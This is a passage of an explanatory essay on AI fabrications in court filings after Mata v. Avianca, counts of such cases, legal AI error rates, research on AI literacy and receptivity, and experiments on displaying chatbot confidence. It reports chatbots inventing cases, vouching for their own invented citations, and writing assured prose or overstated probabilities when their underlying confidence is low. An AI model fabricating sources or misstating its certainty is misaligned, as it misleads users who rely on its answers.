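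Someone who believes this can also explain away a failed search. Schwartz couldn't find *Varghese* elsewhere, but he reasoned that "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere" and that it might be unpublished or hard to get. He knew his own subscription was incomplete. He had also found two of ChatGPT's other cases on Fastcase, which may well have made the rest look more credible.

When asked whether *Varghese* was a real case, ChatGPT only composed another likely reply, probably in a conversation that already described the case as real, so its answer was not independent evidence. Asking ChatGPT about its own cases would be sensible if it ran a new search for each question.

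Believing that the chatbot was a search engine doesn't excuse everything Schwartz did. A lawyer who finds a decision with a real search engine still has to read it before citing it, and the opening passages of *Varghese* would have shown that something was wrong. LoDuca's mistake didn't depend on any belief about chatbots, because he trusted a colleague of more than 25 years. Castel also rejected Schwartz's claim that he could not imagine until May that the cases were invented, since by then both Avianca's lawyers and the court had failed to find them. Schwartz faced punishment, so he had an obvious reason to present his mistake as innocent. But he typed "show me more cases" before anyone had complained, as people do with search engines, which suggests that his belief was sincere.

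### Which later cases the belief explains

Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. It found that in many of them the lawyer had not understood that AI tools can be wrong, though it doesn't say how many. About 90% of the firms had 25 lawyers or fewer. Such firms may lack good databases, as Schwartz's did, or time and staff, but they also make up much of the profession, so many of the cases would involve them anyway.

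A British case from 2026 resembles Schwartz's more closely. A senior prosecutor cited a non-existent case to the High Court in London, and two judges called her explanation unsatisfactory. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes the *Guardian*, which understood that the citation came from an AI response during an internet search. If so, she really was using a search engine, and her mistake was to treat its AI-written answer as a search result.

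In other cases, lawyers submitted false material even after learning that their AI tool invented things, so a better explanation of chatbots would not have helped. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, a lawyer admitted revising a brief with AI without checking its citations. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026), the corrected version removed the quotation marks from invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a New York appeal in which a lawyer kept citing fake cases after his opponent had pointed out the first six, for a total of 23.

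Several lawyers have told courts that they had no time to check. These explanations are weak evidence, because lawyers who give them usually want a lighter penalty. *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted* (Belanger, 2025) reviewed 23 cases and found that judges often said the easiest way to reduce a sanction was to admit using AI. A lawyer who confesses to a misunderstanding may therefore be telling the truth and also helping their own case.

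### Counting the cases

The programmer Simon Willison had expected the publicity around *Mata* to make many lawyers more careful, but two years later he called that expectation naive (Willison, 2025). By then Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches lawyers to analyse data, had started a public database of court decisions about AI fabrications. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

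Charlotin finds cases through referrals, searches and software that extracts details from decisions. According to his page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, a case qualifies only if a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark and finds or implies that someone relied on fabricated material, usually fake citations. An opponent's accusation is not enough, though he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed that AI was involved.

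Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database in October 2026, when it held 2,184 cases. Of the 1,492 American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' cases recorded a professional sanction, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers. The lawyers' cases rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

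This increase doesn't show that chatbots became less accurate. Calculating an error rate would require the number of filings people prepared with AI, which nobody knows. Suppose 1,000 lawyers use chatbots and 5% of them submit a filing that cites an invented case, which makes 50 filings. If 10,000 lawyers then use better chatbots and only 1% make the mistake, the number doubles to 100 even though the error rate has fallen. The database also misses fabrications that nobody noticed, and it grows when courts or researchers look harder for them.

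*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, published by Clio, which sells software to law firms, estimates that there has been one documented case for every 41,000 American lawsuits since the start of 2023. The 41,000 include lawsuits in which nobody used AI, so the figure isn't an error rate for AI.

New cases have become less frequent. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to 23 November. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools, and says he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". The fall is encouraging, but the counts are not error rates, and later searches may add cases to the recent quarters.

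### Rules, guidance and fines

Some courts now tell people to check AI output, or to certify that they have done so. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* describes a standing order in southern Texas that tells people to check it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new state rule that requires people to verify in their filings that legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Among the federal appeals courts, the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for everyone but declined to adopt one, while the Ninth Circuit required one firm it had sanctioned to provide certifications for two years.

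Certification would have added little in *Mata*. Under the federal rules, a lawyer's signature already certifies a reasonable inquiry into the law, and LoDuca had also declared under penalty of perjury that his filing was true. A form stating that chatbots invent cases might have alerted Schwartz. It would probably do less for a lawyer who already knows this and signs in a hurry, as Pfefferkorn expects some to do.

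In guidance published in July 2024, the American Bar Association told law firms' managers to set clear policies on AI. Dozens of new cases followed, but the guidance may have helped some lawyers avoid the mistake, and they would not appear in any database. The guidance also doesn't reach people without lawyers, who account for most of the American cases. In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson of Princeton University report that the court instructions they examined for such people do not mention AI. They recommend adding a warning and free tools for checking citations.

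Vaquill puts the median fine for American lawyers at $3,000 and the largest at $110,204, though these figures include legal fees as well as penalties. At least one court has written that lighter sanctions had not deterred lawyers. Another judge, quoted in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), wrote that ignorance of AI's risks "is no longer an excuse", but also sent the lawyer on a three-hour course. Comparing similar courts before and after one of them raised its fines would give better evidence of whether higher fines deter lawyers than judges' impressions do.

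A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations and quotations but refused to award legal fees to his opponents because they had not alerted it to the fabrications. ABA Journal reports that courts have since used stronger language about lawyers who miss an opponent's fake cases. The risk of losing fees or being criticized gives opposing lawyers, who have no stake in the citations being real, a reason to check them too.

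### How often current tools invent law

Legal research companies have tried to make their AI tools work more like the search engine Schwartz imagined. With *retrieval*, software searches a collection of legal documents and gives the model the passages it finds before the model answers. The model can still misreport those passages, as it can with web searches. A study published in 2025 found errors in 17 to 33% of answers from such tools. beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026) reports Charlotin's finding that most of the companies he tracked had overclaimed and later backtracked, at least implicitly.

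Older figures for chatbots without retrieval are much worse. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found rates from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2 on questions about federal court cases. People still quote these figures, but the models are now several generations old.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested retrieval systems on European data-protection law and a national civil code. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested whether models could cite Thai statutes from memory.

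| Study | Model | What counts as an error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Liu and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-3.5 | Citation to a non-existent or wrongly named case | About 25% |
| | GPT-4o (mid-2024) | Same | 1.23% |
| | GPT-5.1 (late 2025) | Same | 6.57% |
| Das and colleagues, August 2026 | GPT-5 with keyword search | Answer with at least one unsupported claim | 8% and 20% |
| | Llama 3 8B with keyword search | Same | 46% and 30% |
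| *NitiBench+*, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Citation to a non-existent law or section | 0.08% |
| | Qwen3-8B | Same | 19.2% |

In the rows for Das and colleagues, the first figure is for the civil code and the second for data-protection law. The three studies count different things, so GPT-5's 20% and GPT-5.1's 6.57% are not comparable. GPT-5's answers on data-protection law contained about 18 claims each, and only 1.5% of those claims were unsupported, but a single unsupported claim made the whole answer count as faulty. With a different search method, the share of faulty answers on the same questions rose from 20% to 36%.

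Gemini 4 Carbon, working without search, had the best result in the table, inventing 3 of 3,995 citations. So at least for Thai statutes, the strongest models now almost never invent citations the way ChatGPT did for Schwartz. Court decisions may be harder, since there are far more of them. Weaker models still invent many citations, and GPT-5.1's result shows that newer models are not always better. The measured rate also depends on the records used for checking, and *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) warns that an incomplete database can make real cases look invented. *NitiBench+* avoided this by leaving out citations that its database could not confirm or rule out.

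Invented cases are also the easiest errors to catch. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service that compares citations with more than 18 million on record. It can show that a case exists, but not that the case supports the argument. In the Princeton tests, GPT-5 with search tools found every non-existent case the researchers had planted. It caught 84% of all planted errors, but its overall score suggests that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. It had particular trouble with wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers.

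In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). A lawyer who knows that chatbots invent cases may look up each citation, find that they all exist, and stop there. To catch a false quotation, the lawyer has to read the decision, which Schwartz and LoDuca also did not do.

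## Experiments on whether knowing less makes people want AI more

Steven Schwartz relied on ChatGPT partly because he did not know how it worked. His case cannot show whether people who know less about AI are generally keener to use it, because courts see only the lawyers who used a chatbot and submitted something false. The marketing researchers Tully, Longoni and Appel tested this with several thousand people in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (2025). They compared *AI literacy*, a person's tested knowledge of AI, with *receptivity*, their willingness to use AI or to have it do a task. In six of the seven studies, and in half of the seventh, people who knew less were more receptive.

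Tully and colleagues asked four groups whether people who know more about AI want to use it more, less, or neither. Between 64% and 74% of each group wrongly said more. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers with higher AI literacy. Chiara Longoni recalled in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025) that chatbots made the same wrong prediction.

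The researchers found the result by accident. Longoni explained that reviewers of a different paper had asked them to check whether an effect depended on AI literacy. They could not find a suitable test, so they wrote one and tried it out by checking that people with high scores were keener on AI. The correlation was negative. They assumed they had made a mistake and repeated the study, but kept getting the same result. They preregistered six of the seven published studies, recording their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out a favourable result afterwards.

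### Measuring knowledge and willingness

The researchers used two multiple-choice tests. For the first, they wrote 47 questions and cut them to 25 with advice from data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. Its topics include what training data is for and where "the cloud" keeps people's files. Some have little to do with AI, such as where not to store passwords. For the second test, they had Claude and ChatGPT each write one question for each of 17 skills on an existing list, and kept the better of each pair.

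Parts of the answer key are debatable. One question on the second test asks how people program AI systems. The listed answer is "computer code", and "data" is counted as wrong, although data does far more than any line of code to shape what a chatbot says. Someone who understands language models well could therefore lose a point. One question in 17 will not reverse the results, but the tests probably measure general familiarity with computing as much as knowledge of how a chatbot works.

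The researchers also measured willingness in several ways.

| Study | Participants | Measure of willingness | Change per extra correct answer |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 1 | 27 countries | Share of people agreeing with four favourable statements about AI | No test (see below) |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Use of AI for four writing assignments, 1 to 5 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool, 1 to 5 | −0.09 |
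| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person for five tasks, 1 to 7 | −0.10 |
| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the statements from Study 1, 1 to 7 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a person for 26 tasks, 1 to 7 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1,006 consumers | The same for ten tasks that seem to need human qualities | −0.12 |
| | | The same for ten tasks that do not | +0.08 |

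The students in Study 2 read a page that ChatGPT had written about a war. They then rated how they would use such a program for assignments that included a report on the start of the First World War and a poem about falling in love in Venice. On the rating scale, 1 meant not using it, 2 using it for ideas, 3 using it for a first draft, and 5 handing in its text unchanged. Each additional correct answer went with a rating 0.05 lower, so students with eight more correct answers gave ratings 0.4 lower on average, which is less than half the distance from "ideas" to "first draft".

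The link is modest. Judging by the paper's test statistics, literacy accounted for about 5% of the variation in the students' willingness, 10% in Study 4 and 0.5% in Study 5. A customer's test score alone would be a poor predictor of whether they wanted an AI product.

Study 1 compared countries. It measured literacy with an index of each country's AI "talent", based on measures such as AI job titles, programming activity and coursework, and it measured willingness with an Ipsos survey from late 2021. In countries with twice the talent score, the share of people agreeing with the favourable statements was about 6 percentage points lower. Adjusting for life expectancy, schooling and income shrank the link by about a third. But a country with many AI engineers does not necessarily have a well-informed public, so Study 1 provides little evidence about which people within a country want AI.

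Study 3 helps rule out some simple explanations for why people who know less about AI want it more. People with higher AI literacy also tended to know more about history, biology, geography and literature, so the AI test might have been measuring general knowledge. But when the researchers adjusted for this, and for gender, wanting to be self-reliant and readiness to adopt new technology, the link became slightly stronger, at −0.11. Fondness for gadgets doesn't explain the link either, because high scorers were readier to adopt technology in general.

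### From mystery to awe

Tully and colleagues explain the link using tasks that seem to need a human quality, such as predicting how funny people will find a joke. Someone who knows about pattern matching can see how a program might do this without a sense of humour, but someone who doesn't may conclude that the program has one. The researchers propose that AI then seems magical, that this produces awe, and that awe makes people want to use it.

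To test this, the researchers asked people in Study 4 how much they agreed with seven statements, such as that AI "seems like wizardry". Each extra correct answer on the literacy test was associated with agreement 0.09 points lower on a seven-point scale. In Study 5, they also asked about awe, including whether thinking about AI gave people goosebumps. Each extra correct answer was associated with an awe score 0.14 lower.

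They then used *mediation analysis* to estimate how much of the link between literacy and willingness these feelings account for. In Study 4, they estimated how much the sense of magic falls with each correct answer, and how much willingness rises with the sense of magic among people with the same test score. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link that the sense of magic accounts for. This was between −0.01 and −0.03, out of a total of −0.10, so most of the link in Study 4 must have some other source. In Study 5, the part accounted for by a sense of magic leading to awe was between −0.02 and −0.05, about the size of the whole link.

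This calculation cannot prove that awe makes people want AI. The researchers measured everything in a single sitting, and people may call AI magical because they already like it. An experiment could settle this by making AI seem more magical to some people than to others.

Tully and colleagues tested whether making AI seem magical increases people's willingness to use it in a supplementary study of 1,032 Americans. Half read about the "enchanting and magical" world of AI-generated music, and the rest read about its "practical and efficient" world. Everyone then rated how likely they were to have AI write a song for a friend's birthday. The magical wording raised willingness by 0.02 on a seven-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. It also did not clearly change the link between AI literacy and willingness. The researchers point out that this link was statistically significant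 only among people who read the magical version, but the difference between the two groups could easily be chance. The experiment doesn't settle the question, because a few sentences may be too weak to make AI seem magical.

### Keener, but not more impressed

In Study 5, the researchers asked how capable AI was of seven tasks, including composing a song, driving a car and piloting a plane. People with eight fewer correct answers rated it about 0.6 lower on a seven-point scale. They were also about 0.7 points more afraid that it might turn against humans or make them obsolete. They were still slightly more willing to use AI, and the link between knowing less and being willing to use it became stronger when the researchers held perceived capability and fear constant.

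People who knew less about AI were more inclined to find it mysterious, but less inclined to find it powerful, than people who knew more. The two claims in the magic-box view therefore did not go together here. People can be awed by AI without thinking that it performs well.

The evidence that people with lower AI literacy see AI as less capable is weaker than some summaries suggest. beSpacific's *Why Understanding AI Doesn't Necessarily Lead People to Embrace It* reproduces part of an article in which the three researchers make this claim. But when they asked another 203 people about the 26 tasks in Study 6, they found no clear difference between low and high scorers in how capable they thought AI was. In a similar group of 202, low scorers did think it less ethical to give AI those tasks. The safe conclusion is only that people who knew less did not rate AI's abilities more highly.

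These ratings also do not show who was right, because none of the seven studies compared people's expectations with what AI could do. A participant who said that AI could definitely pilot a plane may have been overrating it, however well he did on the test. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) warn in *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, an article for marketers, that people with low literacy may overestimate what AI can do. That could still be true of particular tasks, since a person with a low opinion of AI in general can still trust a court case it invented.

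### Tasks that do not seem to need a human

If awe comes from seeing a machine do something human, the link should be weaker for tasks that seem less human. In Study 6, the researchers had other people rate how much each of the 26 tasks called for distinctly human qualities, such as humour, and how much it called for qualities that people and machines share, such as logic. The gap between low and high scorers was smaller for tasks that seemed less human.

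The 26 tasks differed in many other ways, so for Study 7 the researchers had Claude write ten pairs of tasks, each pair from a single field. In art, one task was to paint an abstract picture expressing inner emotions, and the other was to copy a portrait from a photograph. In health care, the tasks were to counsel people at the end of life and to analyse medical test results. In cooking, they were to invent a fusion dish that represents a culture and to scale up a recipe for six people to feed a hundred. Each participant saw only one kind of task.

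For the human-seeming tasks, willingness to use AI fell by 0.12 points with each additional correct answer, as in the earlier studies. For the other tasks, it rose by 0.08 points. People who answered eight more questions correctly were therefore about one point less willing to let AI invent a dish, paint a picture or counsel the dying, and about 0.6 points more willing to let it do arithmetic, copying and analysis.

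This fits the theory, but participants in Study 7 were not asked whether any of the tasks seemed magical. The tasks also differ in how easily someone can check the result. A cook can check whether a recipe for six has been correctly scaled up to serve a hundred, but there is no way to verify that a painting expresses inner emotions. People who know more about AI may prefer it for tasks where its mistakes are easy to catch, which would produce the same reversal even if no task seemed magical.

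The result could also arise because people who know a subject usually draw sharper distinctions within it. If well-informed people preferred a person for counselling and a machine for test results, while people with no firm views stayed near the middle of the scale for both, the lines would slope in opposite directions. Participants who clicked without reading would have much the same effect, and they would also do badly on the test. The researchers used attention checks to guard against this, though some were as easy as subtracting 4 from 12. In Study 2, 42% of the students failed a harder check, but the result held without them. Since the data are public, anyone could check whether low scorers' answers cluster near the middle.

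### A second look at what people had used

Only one of the studies of individuals, Study 3, asked about people's past use of AI. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalysed its data separately for each of the five kinds of tool. About two-thirds of participants had used a writing assistant such as ChatGPT in the previous six months. For each of the other four kinds (image generators, website designers, health apps and productivity tools), between 65% and 78% had never used one.

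Inouzhe Valdes reproduced the overall link, but found that it came mainly from the less common tools. The estimated chance of never having used such a tool was 50% for people with very low literacy scores and 82% for people with very high ones. For writing assistants, the figures were 27% and 35%, and the difference was not statistically significant. It became significant in some models with the controls that Tully and colleagues had used, so Inouzhe Valdes does not claim that the link for writing assistants is zero.

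This doesn't fit the theory well, because the link was weakest for writing, which is surely one of the most human tasks on the list. The link was stronger for a group of tools that included inbox managers and sleep monitors, which few people would find awe-inspiring. However, that group also included image generators, and the combined figures do not show how much each tool contributed. Careless answers could also have produced this pattern, because someone who ticks boxes at random will report using several products that hardly anyone uses.

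The studies are also getting old. Ipsos collected the answers for Study 1 a year before ChatGPT came out, and the students in Study 2 judged a very early version of it. Chatbots have since become much more capable and, for many people, ordinary. Awe tends to fade with familiarity, and Tully and colleagues expect that better AI and changing habits may alter the link. In the 2026 Rutgers survey, daily users scored about the same as other adults, whereas they should have scored lower if people who know less were still much heavier users.

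### Studies that find the opposite

Several other studies report that people with higher AI literacy like AI more. In *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students*, a survey of 1,482 students, those with higher literacy had more favourable attitudes (a correlation of 0.29) and less anxiety (−0.43). In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), which had 200 participants, people who rated their own literacy higher were more willing to seek out such agents for themselves (0.37). *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes* reports a similar result for trainee teachers.

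Much of the conflict probably comes from how researchers measure literacy. Finney, Mehou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy of Incoming American College Students*, point out that the most common measures ask people to rate themselves, and mix what people think they know with their attitudes or habits. People who use AI every day will probably say they are good at it, so a positive correlation is partly built into the question. Confidence is also a poor guide to knowledge of AI. Hornberger, Bewersdorff and colleagues (2025), in *A multinational assessment of AI literacy among university students*, tested 1,465 students in three countries and found that American students knew less than German students but were more confident.

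The studies also measure different outcomes. A nurse may have a good opinion of AI and still not want it to comfort a patient. The two sides' results on fear are consistent, since people with higher literacy were less afraid of AI in Study 5 and less anxious in the nursing survey. *Latent profiles of college students' AI literacy* argues that people who do not understand how AI works resist it because they become uncertain and distrustful. The results on fear support the claim about uncertainty and distrust, but the low scorers in Study 5 did not resist AI.

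These differences do not explain everything. Zhang, Rice and Wang surveyed 947 American college students and found that those with higher AI literacy used ChatGPT more for academic work, which is hard to reconcile with Study 2. Different kinds of knowledge may also have different effects. In *Why (not) use AI?* (2025), people who understood AI ethics better found AI less acceptable, while people who used it often found it more acceptable. Tully and colleagues checked for such a difference in their own tests, but questions on AI's limits and ethics showed the same negative link as technical questions. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a research review, also reports findings in both directions.

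None of these surveys changed what participants knew about AI. The seven studies by Tully and colleagues did not test what happens when people learn about AI, although Tangermann, in *The Tech Industry Has a Dirty Secret*, presented them as showing that people trust it less as they learn more. The researchers measured literacy rather than trying to raise it because they thought it was hard to change quickly, but a later experiment, *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), did raise literacy scores. The closest to a causal test is the video experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which an explanation did not clearly change how much people relied on a chatbot. If explanations do put people off AI, the effect of a short one is probably small.

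### What sellers gain from the magic

Tully and colleagues warn that efforts to demystify AI may reduce its appeal, and suggest that companies selling to people with low AI literacy "may benefit from promoting an aura of magic". They add that this is not a call to exploit such customers, and that products should serve their needs.

*The less people know about AI, the more they use it*, a Science Says newsletter for marketers, is less careful. It advises companies to aim AI products at people with little technical understanding and to "mention magic" when describing the products. Regulators could do little about such wording because it is puffery.

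The advice goes beyond the evidence. The only experiment in the paper that described AI as magical made people no more willing to use it, though a company could still try the tactic, since calling a product magical costs nothing. Longoni also told the Capitol Forum that giving AI the wrong sort of allure could backfire, because people with low AI literacy are already more afraid of it, but nobody has tested this either. She said the companies that had contacted the team were proud to sell their products openly, but acknowledged that a company planning to prey on customers would be unlikely to get in touch.

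In slides for a 2025 webinar, Stephanie Tully and colleagues say that consumers need to know enough to use AI responsibly and to recognise bias and misuse. According to Tangermann, Tully told the *Wall Street Journal* that people should be able to tell "when AI might have important limitations". This is more practical than teaching everyone how a neural network works, but the researchers' own tests cover little of this knowledge.

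*Knowing less about AI makes people more open to having it* (The Next Web, 2025) calls for teaching that preserves some of the excitement about AI, and describes a tricky balance between helping people understand it and keeping them open to it. But a teacher has less reason than a company selling AI to care how much people use it. Longoni told the Capitol Forum that adopting AI too little can cause harm, as can adopting it too much, and that policy should match its use to its real benefits. That is a better goal for teachers. A course that achieved it might make people keener to have AI analyse test results and less keen to have it counsel the dying, and a survey that averaged the two answers could easily find no change.

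## Experiments on showing users how sure a chatbot is

General knowledge about AI is not enough for users to tell whether a particular answer is right, so several groups of researchers have tried showing them how sure the chatbot is of each answer, either as a number or in a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". This helps only if the answers marked as doubtful are wrong more often and users treat them differently.

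### Measuring calibration

*Calibration* is the match between how sure someone is of their answers and how often those answers are right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. A chatbot's *confidence* is the probability it assigns to its own answer being right, and need not involve any feeling of being sure.

The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. Researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and take the gap between average confidence and the share of right answers in each group. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

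error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. It rates 60 of its answers as 90% sure, and 42 of them (70%) are right, so the gap is 0.2. It rates the other 40 as 60% sure, and 20 of them (50%) are right, so the gap is 0.1. The error is

0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.16

A perfectly calibrated chatbot would score zero. The formula includes the size of each gap but not its direction, so a chatbot that was not sure enough could also score 0.16. This one was too sure in both groups.

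A chatbot's confidence ratings can have a low calibration error without being useful. If a chatbot is right half the time and rates every answer as 50% sure, its calibration error is zero, but users can't tell which answers to check. Researchers therefore also measure *discrimination*. They pair each right answer with each wrong one and calculate the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

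### What the models' numbers contained and their prose left out

Researchers can estimate a language model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens, even when its answer sounds certain. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared this confidence, which users could not see, with how likely users thought the answers were to be correct. The models they used (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are now several generations old, so the results are best treated as historical.

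GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions, ranging from high-school to professional level. The researchers measured each model's confidence as the probability it gave to the letter of its chosen answer, compared with the other letters. GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions in a few words. The researchers then asked it whether each answer was true, and used the probability it gave to "true" as its confidence.

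In all, 301 people in the United States took part. Each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, but not its hidden confidence in those answers, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. In the first experiment, they read the explanations as the models normally wrote them. The models' confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with discrimination scores between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only slightly better than guessing.

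Participants were also worse calibrated than the models, mostly because they overestimated how often the multiple-choice answers were right. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, their calibration error was about 0.29, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers wanted questions from the whole range of model confidence, which probably gave them more hard ones than usual, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% right. Someone used to a more accurate chatbot would tend to guess too high. But that doesn't explain why participants had such trouble telling right answers from wrong ones.

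For the second experiment, the researchers had the models rewrite their explanations in nine versions, which combined three levels of confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People gave much lower estimates after reading "I am not sure". They trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". But long explanations did not help them spot wrong answers. The discrimination score was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

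Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model might write confident prose even when its internal confidence in an answer is low. First, the people whose judgements developers use in training may favour long, assured answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) also names this training as a source of overconfident wording. Second, once the model has written "The answer is A", the most likely continuation is an argument for A. The experiments tested neither explanation.

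The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording matched the hidden number. To estimate this without building such a chatbot, they went back to the second experiment and kept only the judgements where the two happened to agree, such as "not sure" on an answer with low confidence. In these cases, participants were much better calibrated than in the first experiment, although generally still worse than the models. They were also better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

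However, the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. A warning that an answer may be wrong is little help to people who have no better source. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### "I'm not sure, but"

For *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers attributed to a fictitious "AI System A". The researchers had taken these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, and half of them were wrong.

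One group saw the answers with no expression of doubt. For a second group, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". For a third, half began with a less personal phrase such as "It's not clear, but". The fourth group had no AI. The table shows the researchers' estimated averages for each group.

| What the group saw | Agreed with the AI | Correct | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
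|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The phrase "I'm not sure, but" reduced users' agreement with the AI by 6 percentage points and raised their accuracy by 9. The less personal "It's not clear" had a weaker effect that could be due to chance. People who saw "I'm not sure" were more likely to attribute the doubt to the AI's limitations, whereas people who saw "It's not clear" more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources. People who saw "I'm not sure" still relied too much on the AI, and when it was wrong, they did much worse than people without AI.

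Kim and colleagues added the phrases at random, so they appeared on right answers as often as on wrong ones. Participants couldn't use the phrases to work out which answers were wrong, so the phrases must have worked by making people more careful. Participants who saw "I'm not sure, but" said they had searched the internet themselves for 34% of the answers with the phrase and 23% of those without it. They were almost as accurate on the answers without the phrase (74%) as on those with it (76%), so the phrase seems to have made them somewhat more careful with every answer.

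Developers need to test how a chatbot words its confidence, because similar phrases can have very different effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) used a simulated trivia game to measure how the opening words of an answer affected whether people relied on it. They relied on answers beginning "I'm pretty confident it's" 84% of the time, "I'm pretty sure it's" 52% of the time, and "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time. A developer who chose the last phrase to signal slight doubt could easily cause people to ignore the answer.

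### When the chatbot is too sure

A real chatbot might sound surest when it is wrong, though it would not express doubt at random. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, May 2026) reported tests in which 11 models from 2024 and 2025 answered questions and gave the probability that each answer was right. On average, the models gave a probability of 88% and were right 79% of the time. A user who relied on these probabilities would expect 12 wrong answers in 100 but get 21.

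The models were too confident on hard questions, such as logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test, and not confident enough on easy ones. To study this, the researchers asked how long a person of a given age and sex would live, and calculated the true probabilities from official life tables. When a guess had to be within one year, the models' stated confidence was 34%, but the true chance of being right was about 10%. When it had to be within 20 years, their stated confidence was 81% and the true chance was 92%. Showing users these numbers would lead them to trust the least reliable guesses too much and the most reliable ones too little.

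Answers with higher confidence were still right more often, so a chatbot's confidence is of some use. If a model's confidence were always 9 points too high, its developer could subtract 9 before showing it. But since the error changes with difficulty, no single correction would work for every question.

*Reasoning models*, a newer kind that writes out intermediate steps before answering, had an average calibration error of 0.037 on the life-expectancy questions, compared with 0.150 for the other models. This calibration is good enough to be useful, though questions about probabilities may suit these models unusually well. Developers have released several generations of models since, and calibration has probably improved further.

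The models were also too sure when the researchers showed them answers, about half of which were fabricated, and asked how likely each was to be right. Steven Schwartz made a similar request when he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case.

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) showed people confidence scores from a model, including the overconfident ones. The 192 participants, all with university degrees, answered eight medical questions with the help of prepared answers from the same small version of GPT-4o. Half of the prepared answers were wrong. Some participants saw no scores. Others saw one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on the words the model had given a low probability.

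None of the scores made people more accurate. Participants were right 65.7% of the time without scores and 61.7% of the time with a single score, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the scores didn't help partly because the model was overconfident. People who saw scores for each step clicked on the AI's links less often (32% of the time, compared with 56% without scores) and did fewer searches of their own. They may have taken the diagram of scores as a sign that someone had already checked the answer.

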